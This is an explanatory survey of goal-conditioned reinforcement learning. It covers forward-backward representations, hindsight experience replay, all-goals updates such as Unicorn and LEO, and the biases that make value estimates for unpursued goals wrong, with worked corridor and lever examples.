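Successor features require someone to choose the features. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) removed this step by predicting how often the agent will visit each state. For any fixed policy, the return on any reward function is the sum, over all states, of the discounted visit count multiplied by the reward in that state.

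A full table of counts would be far too large, so Touati and Ollivier approximate it with two embeddings. The forward embedding, F(s, a, z), summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The backward embedding, B(s′), summarises how the agent can get to state s′. Their dot product estimates the discounted visits to s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. The method then handles a new reward in three steps:

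1. Average the backward embeddings of recorded states, weighting each by its reward, to get a vector z.
2. Estimate the value of each action as F(s, a, z) · z.
3. Take the action with the highest value.

The same vector z can stand for both the reward and the policy because Touati and Ollivier define policy z as the one that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the embeddings are exact, this product is also the policy's true return on the new reward, so the policy is greedy with respect to its own values and therefore optimal. For the goal of reaching a single state g, z is B(g).

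Training uses recorded moves and randomly drawn values of z, with no rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this "pseudo reward-free" because each z still stands for some reward. A new goal is therefore only partly new to the network, which has already trained on many random vectors of the same kind.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and Ms Pacman, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. With long enough embeddings, it matched methods designed for reaching goals. It could also handle rewards that those methods cannot handle after training, such as reaching the nearer of two targets or avoiding forbidden areas on the way to one. For these rewards, Touati and Ollivier showed example routes rather than success rates. Short embeddings blurred the location of the reward, and in one maze an agent with embeddings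 of length 25 often stopped right next to its goal instead of reaching it.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, ran a broader comparison on 13 tasks. With good training data, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on the same data with rewards included. Results for successor features varied widely with the choice of features. They also note that both methods are exactly optimal only for a limited family of rewards, whose dimension is the length of the embeddings.

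Full training of F also covers mismatched pairs of policy and reward, so in principle the network can estimate the return on goal B while the agent pursues goal A. But choosing actions requires only the matched estimates, and for successor features, Touati and colleagues got better performance by training on matched pairs alone. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to neglect the mismatched estimates, which predict the return on goals the agent is not pursuing.

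### Generalisation in 2026

By 2026, a single network could handle a wide range of new goals within one environment, but no method did so reliably for every goal. Researchers now call such networks behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) combined forward-backward representations with recordings of movement to control a humanoid body. The model could imitate motions, reach goals and maximise new rewards without further training, and it was competitive with task-specific methods. *BFM-Zero* (2025) extended this approach to controlling a humanoid robot.

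The goals a network can represent still depend on what its embeddings contain. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) notes that the backward embedding in the BFM-Zero controller receives only the robot's own state, such as its joint positions and velocities. A reward for opening a door cannot be computed from that input, so the controller cannot directly represent it as a goal.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, show that exact forward-backward embeddings need at least as many numbers as there are state–action pairs. The five-cell corridor, with two moves per cell, would need 10, and an environment with continuous states would need infinitely many. With shorter embeddings, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some reward. This is a worst case, and results can still be good for the rewards people usually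 care about. But Zheng and colleagues also found that training failed to converge to the correct values in an environment with just three states, even after 100,000 updates.

They attribute the difficulty to a circular dependency between F and the policy. Their alternative, one-step FB, avoids this by learning visit counts only for the behaviour in the training data. Given a new goal, it estimates the return that this behaviour would collect after each action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. One-step FB scored higher than the original method in eight of ten groups of tasks, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest gain was for a four-legged robot, from 246 to 645. So an agent can sometimes do better on a new goal by using estimates for a policy that does not pursue it.

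One-step FB remained weak at reaching specific states. In a task with a single cube, the original method scored 2 and one-step FB scored 3, while HILP, which explicitly learns distances to goals, scored 30. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a single goal state gives their method too little information, because it supplies only one backward embedding. Network design also matters for ordinary goal-conditioned value functions. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the advantage of one leading method to its architecture rather than its training objective. When the researchers replaced that architecture with a plain network, the method failed to learn usable values.

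Finding the z that represents a new goal can be difficult. Researchers call these methods "zero-shot" because they need no further training, but *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they usually need data labelled with the new reward to find z. This makes them unsuited to succeeding at an unfamiliar task on the first attempt with no prior data. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) emphasises that if the reward comes from a user's live feedback, for example, the agent has to explore before it can observe any. Even with labelled data, the usual regression can fail because it minimises the average error over all states, which may leave the reward inaccurate in the few states where it is high. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies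 this as a reason for poor policies and proposes a correction.

Describing the goal in words avoids the need for labelled rewards. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for robot value models, includes general-purpose systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Given an instruction and images of a robot at work, they estimate how far the task has progressed, without training on that task. Progress differs slightly from return because it need not depend on what the robot will do next. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that recordings of steady success cannot distinguish a model that tracks progress from one that tracks elapsed time, so tests must include failures, reversals and recoveries.

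## Learning about one goal from experience gathered for another

A network can generalise to goals it never trained on, but its estimates are usually better for goals it did train on. Although an agent pursues only one goal at a time, a single episode can train the estimates for many other goals, including some that the agent has never pursued.

An agent can learn about one goal from experience gathered for another because the commanded goal changes the agent's actions but not how the world responds to them. A program can therefore score a recorded move later for any goal whose reward it can compute. Kaelbling's all-goals update works for the same reason.

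### One move, three goals

In the five-cell corridor, suppose an operator commands goal A (cell 1), and a random exploratory action takes the agent from cell 3 to cell 4. The learning target for moving right from cell 3 is the reward plus 0.9 times the highest value available from cell 4. As before, reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the sum.

| Goal | Reward for entering cell 4 | Highest value from cell 4 | Learning target |
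|---|---|---|---|
| A (cell 1) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| B (cell 5) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reach cell 4 | 1 | none, because the sum stops | 1 |

The move was a mistake for goal A, since moving left would have been worth 0.9, but it was the correct first step toward goal B. It also achieved the goal of reaching cell 4, which the agent had not been given.

The targets for A and B are correct only if the estimates for cell 4 are. If every estimate were still 0, these two targets would also be 0, and only the third would change the network's estimates. A goal the agent has just reached provides a reward immediately, but for the other goals, value must first spread back to cell 4 from the ends of the corridor.

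The learning method also has to be off-policy. After its detour, the agent turns round and walks to cell 1, so its actual return on B is 0. A method that averaged whole returns would include that 0 in its estimate for moving right, even for an agent pursuing B. Q-learning avoids this because its target uses the estimated value of the best next action for B.

### Hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues built this idea into hindsight experience replay (HER), a method that relabels past experience with goals the agent happened to reach. They compare it to a hockey player learning from a shot that misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm would learn only that the shot failed, but the player can also infer that it would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

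The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The researchers choose an off-policy learning algorithm, a rule for picking extra goals, and a reward function that can score any step for any goal. They start with untrained networks and an empty replay buffer, which is a store of past steps.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a goal and a starting state.
3. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on the state and the commanded goal, with some random variation. The program records the state that follows.
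4. When the episode ends, the program goes back over its steps. It computes each step's reward for the commanded goal and stores the step with that goal.
5. For each step, the program also picks some extra goals, usually ones that the agent reached during the episode. It computes the reward again for each extra goal and stores another copy of the step with that goal in place of the commanded one.
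6. The learning algorithm draws random batches of steps from the buffer and updates the networks. Then the next episode begins.

Only the fifth step is new. The learning algorithm treats the relabelled copies exactly like the originals, so HER works with any off-policy method. In the simplest version, the only extra goal is whatever the agent had achieved by the end of the episode.

The method needs a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. This is easy when the goal is a position for a box, because the program can use the box's current position as the goal. It is harder when the goal is a sentence such as "tidy the table".

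### Bits and robot arms

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the row matches the target, and an episode has as many steps as the row has bits.

Suppose the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1111. The agent flips the first bit, the third, the third again and then the second, which leaves 1100. Every reward is −1, so the episode contains no example of success. If the program replaces the target with 1100, the last flip reaches the goal, and the network can learn that flipping the second bit of 1000 produces 1100.

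Using ordinary Q-learning on a neural network, the agent could solve the task only for rows of up to 13 bits, but adding HER let it easily solve rows of up to 50. A 13-bit row has 8,192 possible settings, so an agent will sometimes hit the target by accident. A 50-bit row has more than a thousand trillion, and an agent can visit only a tiny fraction of them in training, so the agent trained with HER must have generalised to many targets it had never reached or been given as goals.

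The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and three tasks:

- pushing a box to a target position on a table;
- hitting a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach;
- picking up a box and holding it at a target position in the air.

The reward was −1 on every step that left the object away from its target and 0 otherwise. Without HER, the actor–critic agent failed at all three tasks. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped slightly, and only with sliding. With HER, the agent learned all three almost perfectly. For pick-and-place, the researchers initially started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, but later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

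"Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) also tested more detailed rewards, based on how far the object was from its target. The agent did worse with these rewards, failing at every task with or without HER. This may be because they punish clumsy attempts to move the box. In some runs, the agent learned not to touch the box at all.

The researchers then transferred the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, which succeeded in two out of five trials. After they retrained the policy in simulation with small random errors in its observations, the robot succeeded in all five. The actor alone chose the robot's actions, since the critic was used only in training.

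### Which goals to replay

The choice of extra goals makes a large difference. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules for choosing them: the final state of the episode, random states from later in the episode, random states from anywhere in the episode, and random states from all of training. For the last three, they also varied the number of extra goals per step.

Every rule except the last performed almost perfectly on pushing and pick-and-place. Only the rule that used later states did so on sliding, and it worked best with four or eight extra goals per step. With more than eight, performance fell because too few of the copies in the buffer had their original goals. One stored copy in five has its original goal when there are four extra goals, and one in nine does when there are eight.

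The corridor suggests why later states are useful as goals. Suppose the agent walks from cell 2 to cell 3 and then to cell 4. If the program relabels the first move with cell 4, the recorded moves form a complete route from cell 2 to the goal. If it relabels the second move with cell 2, the agent has already left the goal, and the episode contains no route back. The estimate for that goal can still improve, but only with the help of other experience.

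*SUN* (2026), which proposes an exploration method, still uses this rule. It relabels stored steps with states the agent reached later, because an agent early in training rarely reaches its commanded goal and almost every stored step would otherwise be an example of failure.

Later researchers have tried to learn more from the same episodes. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, argue that relabelling alone leaves useful information unused and introduces some bias. Their method also encourages the actor to consider the actions it would take to reach goals visited earlier, since one of those goals may lie on the way to the commanded one.

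### When only one goal matters

HER can help even when an agent has only one goal to pursue. Andrychowicz and colleagues repeated the robot experiments with the same target in every episode, and HER still performed much better than the ordinary method. Learning to put the box in other places helped the agent learn to put it at the target.

The agent learned faster still when the commanded goal varied between episodes, so the researchers recommend training on many goals even when only one matters. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) reached a different conclusion with a different algorithm. Their critic learns to distinguish states that came later in an episode from states drawn at random. Like HER, their algorithm uses states the agent has reached as goals.

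Liu and colleagues commanded the same hard goal in every training episode, such as a peg inserted in a hole. This worked better than commanding a human-designed range of goals from easy to hard. Random behaviour produced no successes in 75 million steps on each of the three robot-arm tasks. The agents first succeeded on these tasks after an average of about 3,200 to 15,900 attempts. Before succeeding, they learned to move the arm, then to push the object, and then to pick it up.

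These agents learned about many goals while pursuing only one. When Liu and colleagues trained the actor only on the hard goal, performance fell. They had expected the critic's estimates for that goal to be meaningless until the agent first reached it, and they can't fully explain why the estimates were good enough to guide the agent to the goal. In both studies, it helped to learn about goals other than the commanded one, but the studies used different algorithms and tasks, so they don't settle how many goals an agent should pursue.

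### Goals that no single state can satisfy

Many useful goals are more complicated than reaching a state. A robot may need to reach a target while saving energy and keeping away from an obstacle. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) extended relabelling to such goals. After an episode, the method draws candidate reward functions and looks for the one that the agent's behaviour suited best.

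One version of the method compares the episode's return on each candidate reward function with the network's estimate of that return, and picks the function on which the agent most exceeded the estimate. Choosing the function with the highest total reward would not work well, because some functions give high rewards for almost any behaviour. Estimates for goals the agent did not pursue thus help to decide what it learns from its past behaviour, even though they played no part in choosing that behaviour.

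The main version instead compares the episode with earlier episodes and uses the network's estimates only to break ties. In tests on simulated robots and simpler moving objects, Li and colleagues found that this version reached better final performance than other relabelling methods, with as little as a fifth of the experience.

Goals described in words raise a further problem, because a program cannot directly determine which instruction a robot has fulfilled. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, used a model that can interpret video and text to do this. In one example, a robot fails to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there. The model relabels the attempt with the instruction to put the tape in the bowl. It can also classify an attempt as having accomplished nothing.

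Xu and colleagues used this method to train a physical robot arm, whose success rate on its task rose from 0% to 56% after 160 attempts. The same training without relabelling reached 22%. In a simulated task, a robot that could not close a microwave learned to do so partly from attempts relabelled as opening it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the robot could reuse what it had learned about the door and about the idea of opening.

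Xu and colleagues train a policy directly, without a goal-conditioned value function, so they have to correct for the change of instruction in another way. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. Over a long attempt, the product becomes too small to be useful, with a median of about two trillionths in their data. They therefore correct each step separately and accept a small bias. Q-learning doesn't need this product because its target already uses the best next action for the new goal.

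Researchers have applied the same idea to language models that carry out tasks over several steps. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) calls HER the "canonical sparse-reward technique" and describes two recent methods that rewrite these models' failed attempts as successes at other goals.

### Unicorn and its neglected goals

HER adds a few goals to each step, chosen from those the agent reached. The alternative is to update the estimates for every goal, as Kaelbling's table did in 1993 and Horde's demons did in 2011. *Unicorn* (Mankowitz, Žídek and colleagues, 2018) did this with a single large network that takes the goal as an input. Up to 200 copies of the agent acted in parallel, each with its own goal to pursue, and sent their experience to a central learner. The learner used all of this experience to update the estimates for every training goal.

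The agents moved around a three-dimensional room containing 64 objects, in four shapes and four colours. Each of the 16 goals was to collect one type of object. In one experiment, the researchers never told the agents to pursue the four goals for cyan objects during training, but the learner still updated its estimates for those goals. The researchers tested these goals with separate copies of the agent, and the learner received none of the test experience.

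The network learned the four goals almost as quickly as the other twelve, although its performance on them levelled off slightly lower. This is strong evidence that an agent can become competent at a goal it never pursued in training. The researchers measured how many objects the agent collected but, as with Horde's control demons, did not check whether its value estimates were accurate.

Another experiment excluded four goals from both the commands given to the agent and the updates to the network. The network could handle these goals only by generalising from the colours and shapes in other goals. It did better than random, but Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent moving around efficiently and picking up the right objects along the way. Performance improved substantially when they added broader training goals, such as collecting anything of a given colour.

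The method was most useful for goals that depend on one another. In a harder version of the room, an agent had to collect a key, a lock, a door and a chest in that order, and collecting one out of order meant starting again. Mankowitz and colleagues trained one agent only to collect chests, and it averaged 0.05 per episode, no better than random behaviour. Unicorn averaged 4.75 when told to collect them.

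The difference came from experience with the easier goals. A quarter of Unicorn's training episodes had the key as their goal, and the agent soon learned to collect it. An agent holding a key bumped into a lock about four times per episode. This earned no reward for the key goal but counted as a success for the lock goal, so the learner used it to improve the lock estimates. Once the agent could collect locks when given that goal, it bumped into doors more often, and later chests.

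This process stopped working when Mankowitz and colleagues added a cake as a fifth object. The agent learned to collect many cakes when the commanded goal was the chest, but it failed when the commanded goal was the cake. An agent can therefore collect a lot of reward for a goal it isn't pursuing and still be unable to pursue that goal on command.

### Learning everything all at once

A network that takes the goal as an input has to run separately for each goal, so updating every goal takes more computation as the number of goals grows. Matthews and colleagues avoid this with Learning Everything all at Once (LEO). Their network takes only the state as input and outputs a table with a row for each goal and a column for each action, so a single pass gives estimates for every goal. To pursue a goal, the agent reads that goal's row and takes the action with the highest value.

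If each cell in the corridor is a goal, a single move from cell 3 to cell 4 would update five estimates. If the estimates at cell 4 are already correct, the targets for goal cells 1 to 5 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0.9.

On the set of 512 Craftax goals, LEO trained 34% more slowly than a method that updates one goal per step. The simple way to do what LEO does is to copy every step once for each goal, but this was 264 times slower than LEO. Matthews and colleagues considered it too slow to include in the rest of their experiments.

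The design lacks some advantages of a UVFA. The set of goals must be finite and fixed in advance, as in Kaelbling's table. The researchers also had to keep the estimates between 0 and 1, since they often grew without limit otherwise. For mazes in which the goal could be any position, they replaced each goal with the nearest point on a grid over the floor. LEO beat the other methods in the smaller maze but only matched the best of them in the larger one.

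In the full version of Craftax, LEO performed significantly better overall than methods that updated only the commanded goal, or that goal plus a few relabelled ones. It improved most on hard goals but was often worse than the simpler methods on easy ones. In a smaller version of the game with 136 goals, LEO did worse overall than its underlying algorithm with HER added.

Matthews and colleagues attribute this weakness to the fact that LEO does not take the goal as an input. A network that receives the goal at the start can use all its layers to extract the information relevant to that goal. LEO has to compute one summary of the state for all 512 goals, even though the agent will use only one row of the output.

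The benefit of LEO also depended on the size of the goal set. When agents trained on random subsets of the Craftax goals, the average performance of a method that updated only commanded goals fell steadily as the set grew, while LEO's stopped falling at about 150 goals. For some goals, such as making a stone pickaxe, a larger set helped, probably because pursuing other goals led the agent to places and materials it needed.

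### Dual LEO and the piece of coal

Matthews and colleagues paired LEO with an ordinary UVFA, calling the combination Dual LEO, to keep LEO's strengths without its weakness on easy goals. Both networks learn from the same experience, but LEO updates its estimates for every goal, while the UVFA updates only its estimate for the commanded one. In one version, the agent chooses actions using a weighted average of the two networks' estimates, with 0.3 on LEO and 0.7 on the UVFA.

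The agent's choice can follow LEO's estimates at first and the UVFA's later. Suppose LEO estimates the value of digging at 0.5 and of walking on at 0.2, while the UVFA has never had a success with this goal and estimates both at 0. With a weight of 0.3 on LEO and 0.7 on the UVFA, the averages are 0.15 and 0.06, so the agent digs. Later, the UVFA has learned estimates of 0.3 for digging and 0.8 for walking on. The averages are now 0.36 and 0.62, so the agent walks on, even though LEO's estimates have not changed.

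Matthews and colleagues looked for this handover in training and illustrated it with the goal of holding exactly one piece of coal. Their account of how the agent learned this goal has four stages:

1. While pursuing other goals, the agent sometimes picks up a piece of coal by accident. LEO updates its estimates for the coal goal, but the UVFA learns nothing about coal from these episodes.
2. LEO's estimates become good enough to lead the agent to coal some of the time. The UVFA's estimates remain close to 0.
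3. When the program commands the coal goal, LEO's estimates largely determine what the agent does, and it sometimes succeeds.
4. These successes have coal as their commanded goal, so the UVFA can finally learn from them. It becomes much better at the task than LEO.

To test this account, the researchers measured how often each network succeeded when it alone chose the actions. LEO began to succeed early but never became very good. The UVFA improved later and ended with a strong policy. An agent trained with only the UVFA's algorithm never learned to get coal, which suggests that the UVFA in Dual LEO depended on the successes LEO made possible.

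The same pattern appeared across many goals in the smaller version of the game. After 50 million steps, the UVFA was usually better at goals the agent had largely mastered, while LEO was often better at those it was still learning. Only LEO had any success on the nine goals with the lowest nonzero success rates.

Another version of Dual LEO performed even better overall. It trains a separate actor, with an extra push toward the action with LEO's highest value estimate. This agent's value network can also be trained to copy LEO's estimates, but the best setting gave this no weight, so LEO's choice of action was useful even when copying its estimates was not.

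The coal case shows that one part of a system can become competent at a goal before the whole agent pursues it reliably, and that this competence can then help the agent succeed when it is told to pursue that goal. But it does not show that the competence came before the agent's first attempt. In the main experiments, the program drew commands at random from a pool of observed goals, and getting a single piece of coal by accident was enough to add the coal goal to that pool. The agent may therefore have tried and failed to get coal many times while LEO was learning. LEO also learned from any such attempts, and a few of them may have succeeded by luck.

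Even so, most of LEO's experience relevant to coal would have come from pursuing other goals. If the pool held 200 goals, the program would choose coal in about one draw out of 200, but LEO would update its coal estimates on every step. Unicorn's four cyan goals are a clearer example of competence at goals an agent has never pursued, because the agent was never told to pursue them during training.

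The agent learned about every goal but did not become good at all of them. After a billion steps in the full game, the version of Dual LEO that averages the two networks managed to hold exactly one piece of coal in 57% of attempts and exactly four in 1%. It never made an iron pickaxe. An all-goals update lets the agent learn from accidental successes, but the agent has nothing to learn from if it never comes close to a goal.

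Matthews and colleagues also ran a version in which the program could command any of the 512 goals, including ones the agent had never observed. Every method performed significantly worse in the full game, but LEO's lead over the methods without all-goals updates grew. When the commanded goal was out of reach, those methods learned little from the episode, while LEO could still use the episode to improve its estimates for the other goals the agent came across.

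## When estimates for unpursued goals are wrong

A network can learn to estimate returns for goals its agent never pursues, but these estimates can be wrong in several ways, and more training doesn't always correct them. The best understood error comes from hindsight relabelling, which stores past attempts again as successes at whatever they reached. If chance affects the outcome, the relabelled copies for a goal include the lucky attempts and leave out the unlucky ones.

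### A lever and ten bins

Suppose an agent can pull a lever that drops a ball into one of ten bins with equal probability. Each bin is a goal, with a reward of 1 if the ball lands in it. The episode then ends. The ball lands in the first bin, g, with probability 0.1 whichever bin the operator commands, so the correct value of pulling the lever for goal g is 0.1.

The program stores every try twice, once with the commanded bin as the goal and once with the bin the ball reached. The agent makes 100 tries with g commanded and 100 with other bins commanded. Of these balls, 10 from the first group and about 10 from the second land in g. The first group adds 100 copies with g as the goal, 10 of them successes, and then 10 more successes when the program relabels those tries with g. The second group adds another 10 relabeled successes. The network therefore trains on 120 copies with g as the goal,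 30 of them successes, and its estimate settles at 0.25.

The estimate is too high because 90 misses are absent. These are the tries under other goals in which the ball also missed g, and the program never stores them with g as their goal. The error grows as the share of tries with g commanded falls:

| Tries with g commanded | Tries with other bins commanded | Copies with goal g | Successes among them | Estimate |
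|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 120 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 900 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

An all-goals update scores every try for g, including the misses. Its estimate is 0.1 in every row, based on 20 successes in 200 tries, 100 in 1,000 or 10 in 100.

If the action reaches g with probability p and g is the commanded goal in a fraction f of the tries, relabelling gives an estimate of p(1 + f)/(p + f). When p is 0.1, the estimate is 0.18 even if the operator always commands g, because the program stores each success twice and each miss once. The estimate is correct when p is 1.

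If the operator commanded all ten bins equally often, we would expect the row with 900 other tries for each bin. Each estimate would then be 0.55, for a total of 5.5. The correct values must add up to 1, because the agent can only pull the lever and the ball lands in one bin. In other problems, correct values for different goals can add up to more than 1 when each assumes a different policy.

All these estimates are wrong because of a fact about the lever that holds whatever the operator commanded. The correct estimate is 0.1, not 1, even if nobody has ever told the agent to aim for g. An estimate for an unpursued goal can therefore be accurate or inaccurate, as a prediction can.

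An error of this size can also change what the agent does. Suppose the agent could instead carry the ball to any bin by a reliable route and receive the reward on the seventh move. With a discount factor of 0.9, that route is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. An agent that estimates the value of pulling the lever at 0.55 will pull it and miss nine times out of ten.

### Why chance matters

Schroecker and Isbell trace the error to how hindsight relabelling chooses goals. A learning algorithm can usually train on an unrepresentative mix of goals without harm, as long as it chooses each goal independently of what the action led to. Hindsight relabelling chooses the goal after the outcome is known, which has the same effect on the network as training in an environment where actions lead to their goals more often than in the real one.

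Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that this error can persist however much data the agent collects. They took an arbitrary environment with finitely many states and added an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. If HER converges in this environment, its values overestimate the freeze action for every goal and every state where the agent isn't already frozen. Like the lever, the action seems to be a good way to reach whichever state it happened to lead to.

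They also proved that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments, because choosing the goal afterwards can't distort the odds of an outcome that was certain. In these environments, the state and action fully determine the next state. This helps explain why HER works well on simulated robot arms, which are usually deterministic. However, the proof assumes that the agent can reach every goal from every starting state.

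Blier and Ollivier tested HER on a torus, where an agent that leaves one side reappears on the opposite side. Each action moves the agent along one axis, with random noise. When they added the freeze action, HER learned to always choose it and failed, while ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning succeeded. In a six-dimensional version without the freeze action, HER learned well, but ordinary Q-learning failed because the agent almost never reached its commanded goal.

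They also proposed an unbiased method, δ-DQN. After each step, it raises the estimate for the goal that the current state achieves, and separately corrects the estimate for a goal drawn without regard to the outcome. The method learned on the torus with the freeze action, but its updates varied so much that it often learned more slowly than HER. It also failed on a simulated box-pushing task that HER could learn. A biased method can therefore be the better choice when a task involves little randomness.

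### Correcting the odds

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, kept hindsight relabelling and corrected for the bias by giving each stored copy a weight. USHER stands for Unbiased Sampling for Hindsight Experience Replay. Its weights depend on how likely hindsight was to pick the goal before the outcome, compared with how likely it was afterwards:

W = P(g before) / [ αP(g before) + (1 − α)P(g after) ]

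Here α is the share of copies whose goal did not depend on the outcome. In the row with 900 other tries, 100 of the 200 copies got g as their goal before the ball fell and 100 got it afterwards, so α is 0.5. Before the ball falls, the chance that g will be chosen in hindsight is 0.1. This chance becomes 1 after a success and 0 after a miss. Each success therefore gets a weight of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and each miss a weight of 0.1/0.05 = 2. The 110 successes count as 20 and the 90 misses as 180, which gives the correct estimate of 0.1.

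Weights can't help if the data contain no misses, for example when the operator never commands g. USHER therefore also stores copies with goals drawn at random from the whole goal space. Some of those copies record failures at goals the agent was not pursuing, failures that relabelling alone would leave out.

The method has to learn the probabilities in the formula, which depend on where the agent was heading. Schramm and colleagues therefore give the critic two goals, one to score and one to pursue, as in the notation V(s, g | h). They prove that when goals are continuous, such as exact positions, this change makes the correct values a stable solution for matched goals without weights. Because a robot almost never lands exactly on its commanded goal, nearly all the copies in which the two goals match have their original goal. But the estimates for mismatched goals remain biased, and they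 can distort the matched ones because both use the same network parameters.

USHER did better than HER in several environments that involve chance:

- On a small grid, a shortcut passed through an area with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. HER learned to take the shortcut, while USHER learned the longer, safe path.
- In a driving task, the car trained with HER ran a red light, while the car trained with USHER waited.
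- A simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind. It succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER.
- A simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal by a short path that was sometimes blocked. Its success rate was near 100% with USHER and about 50% with HER, which kept driving it into the obstacle.

On the physical wheeled robot, USHER succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and HER in 4 of 10, which is too few trials to show a reliable difference. In the simulated robot-arm tasks, which are deterministic, the two methods performed about equally well.

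USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. It also limits how far the weights can vary to keep training stable, which adds a little bias. The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This was not true of the throwing task, because the wind stayed the same throughout an episode but the robot could not observe it. USHER underestimated its reward on that task, although it still threw more accurately than HER.

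### Goals that nothing can reach

If g is unreachable, p is 0, and the formula for the lever gives a correct estimate of 0 as long as the operator sometimes commands g. If the operator never does, the program has no copies with g as their goal, and relabelling never adds any because no attempt ends at g. The formula then gives 0/0, and the network's estimate depends entirely on how the network generalises from other goals.

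Cell 6 in the corridor is such a goal. It is walled off, but the network wrongly values it at 0.6 from cell 5. HER would never relabel an attempt with cell 6. An all-goals update that included cell 6 would correct the error gradually, because each time the agent bumped into the wall, the target would be 0.9 times the current estimate. If each update moved the estimate all the way to the target, it would fall from 0.6 to 0.54 after one bump, 0.486 after two, and about 0.07 after 20.

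These errors matter most when an agent picks its own goals. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that use a generative model to propose subgoals and then plan a route through them. Some proposed subgoals are impossible, and an agent that overrates them may build its plan around them.

In one grid game, an agent must collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava, and then defeat a monster. The agent can't put either item down. For one of the agents studied, about 3% of the proposed subgoals were states that could never occur in the game, such as a grid without an agent. About 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach, such as not having the sword after picking it up.

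Standard relabelling takes its goals from a single episode, so it gives the network little or no experience of either kind of impossible goal. Zhao and colleagues added a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach each proposed subgoal. If the agent can't reach the subgoal, each update pushes the estimate upwards, provided that the subgoal appears in the training data. They made sure it did in two ways:

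1. They relabelled some steps with subgoals that the generator had proposed, including ones that do not exist in the game.
2. They relabelled others with states from different episodes of the same task. For example, an agent that has only the sword might get the goal of having only the shield, a state it reached in an earlier episode by collecting the items in the opposite order.

Half of the training data still used goals from the same episode, because the agent mostly needs accurate estimates for nearby goals. Each of the two kinds of added goal made up a quarter of the data. The researchers trained agents on 50 layouts of the game for 1.5 million steps, repeated the experiment 20 times, and tested the agents on new layouts. The added network made the estimates for both kinds of impossible subgoal considerably more accurate. The agents then chose impossible subgoals less often and succeeded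 more often on the new layouts.

Zhao and colleagues could measure these errors because the game was simple enough for them to calculate which states the agent could reach. That is rarely possible in more realistic environments, so an error about an unreachable goal could easily go unnoticed.

### Estimates that grow without limit

All-goals updates avoid hindsight bias because they include failed attempts, but their errors can still compound. Temporal-difference learning corrects one estimate partly by using another, a method called bootstrapping. If the second estimate is too high and the agent never tests it, further updates can make the error grow.

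An example adapted from a textbook shows how this happens. Suppose a network has a single adjustable weight, w. For some goal, it estimates the value of moving right from cell 3 as w and the value of moving right from cell 4 as 2w. The agent is pursuing a different goal, so it moves from cell 3 to cell 4 and then always turns back. The move to cell 4 brings no reward, so with a discount factor of 0.9, its target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The current estimate is only w, so an update with a step size of 0.1 raises w by 8%.

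That update also raises the estimate for cell 4, so the next target is higher. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. If the agent went right from cell 4 and found nothing there, that step would reduce w. An agent pursuing the goal would take that step because the network's estimate for it is high, but this agent is heading elsewhere.

This is why Matthews and colleagues had to bound LEO's estimates. LEO builds on an algorithm that controls overestimation by normalising the signals within the network. This works well enough when the training data come from something close to the policy the network is evaluating, but LEO updates its estimates for every goal using data that mostly come from pursuing other goals, so normalisation was not enough. They passed every estimate through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, where the correct values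 in their game lie.

The sigmoid stopped the values from diverging, but a bounded estimate can still be wrong. An estimate of 0.95 for a goal worth 0.1 is within the range. The limit comes from what the researchers know about the rewards, and it doesn't identify which goals the network has overestimated.

### Lucky routes in recorded data

Errors can be harder to correct in offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Offline methods often need to join fragments of different recordings. For example, if one recording goes from cell 1 to cell 3 and another from cell 3 to cell 5, the network can learn a route from cell 1 to cell 5, even though no recording shows the whole route.

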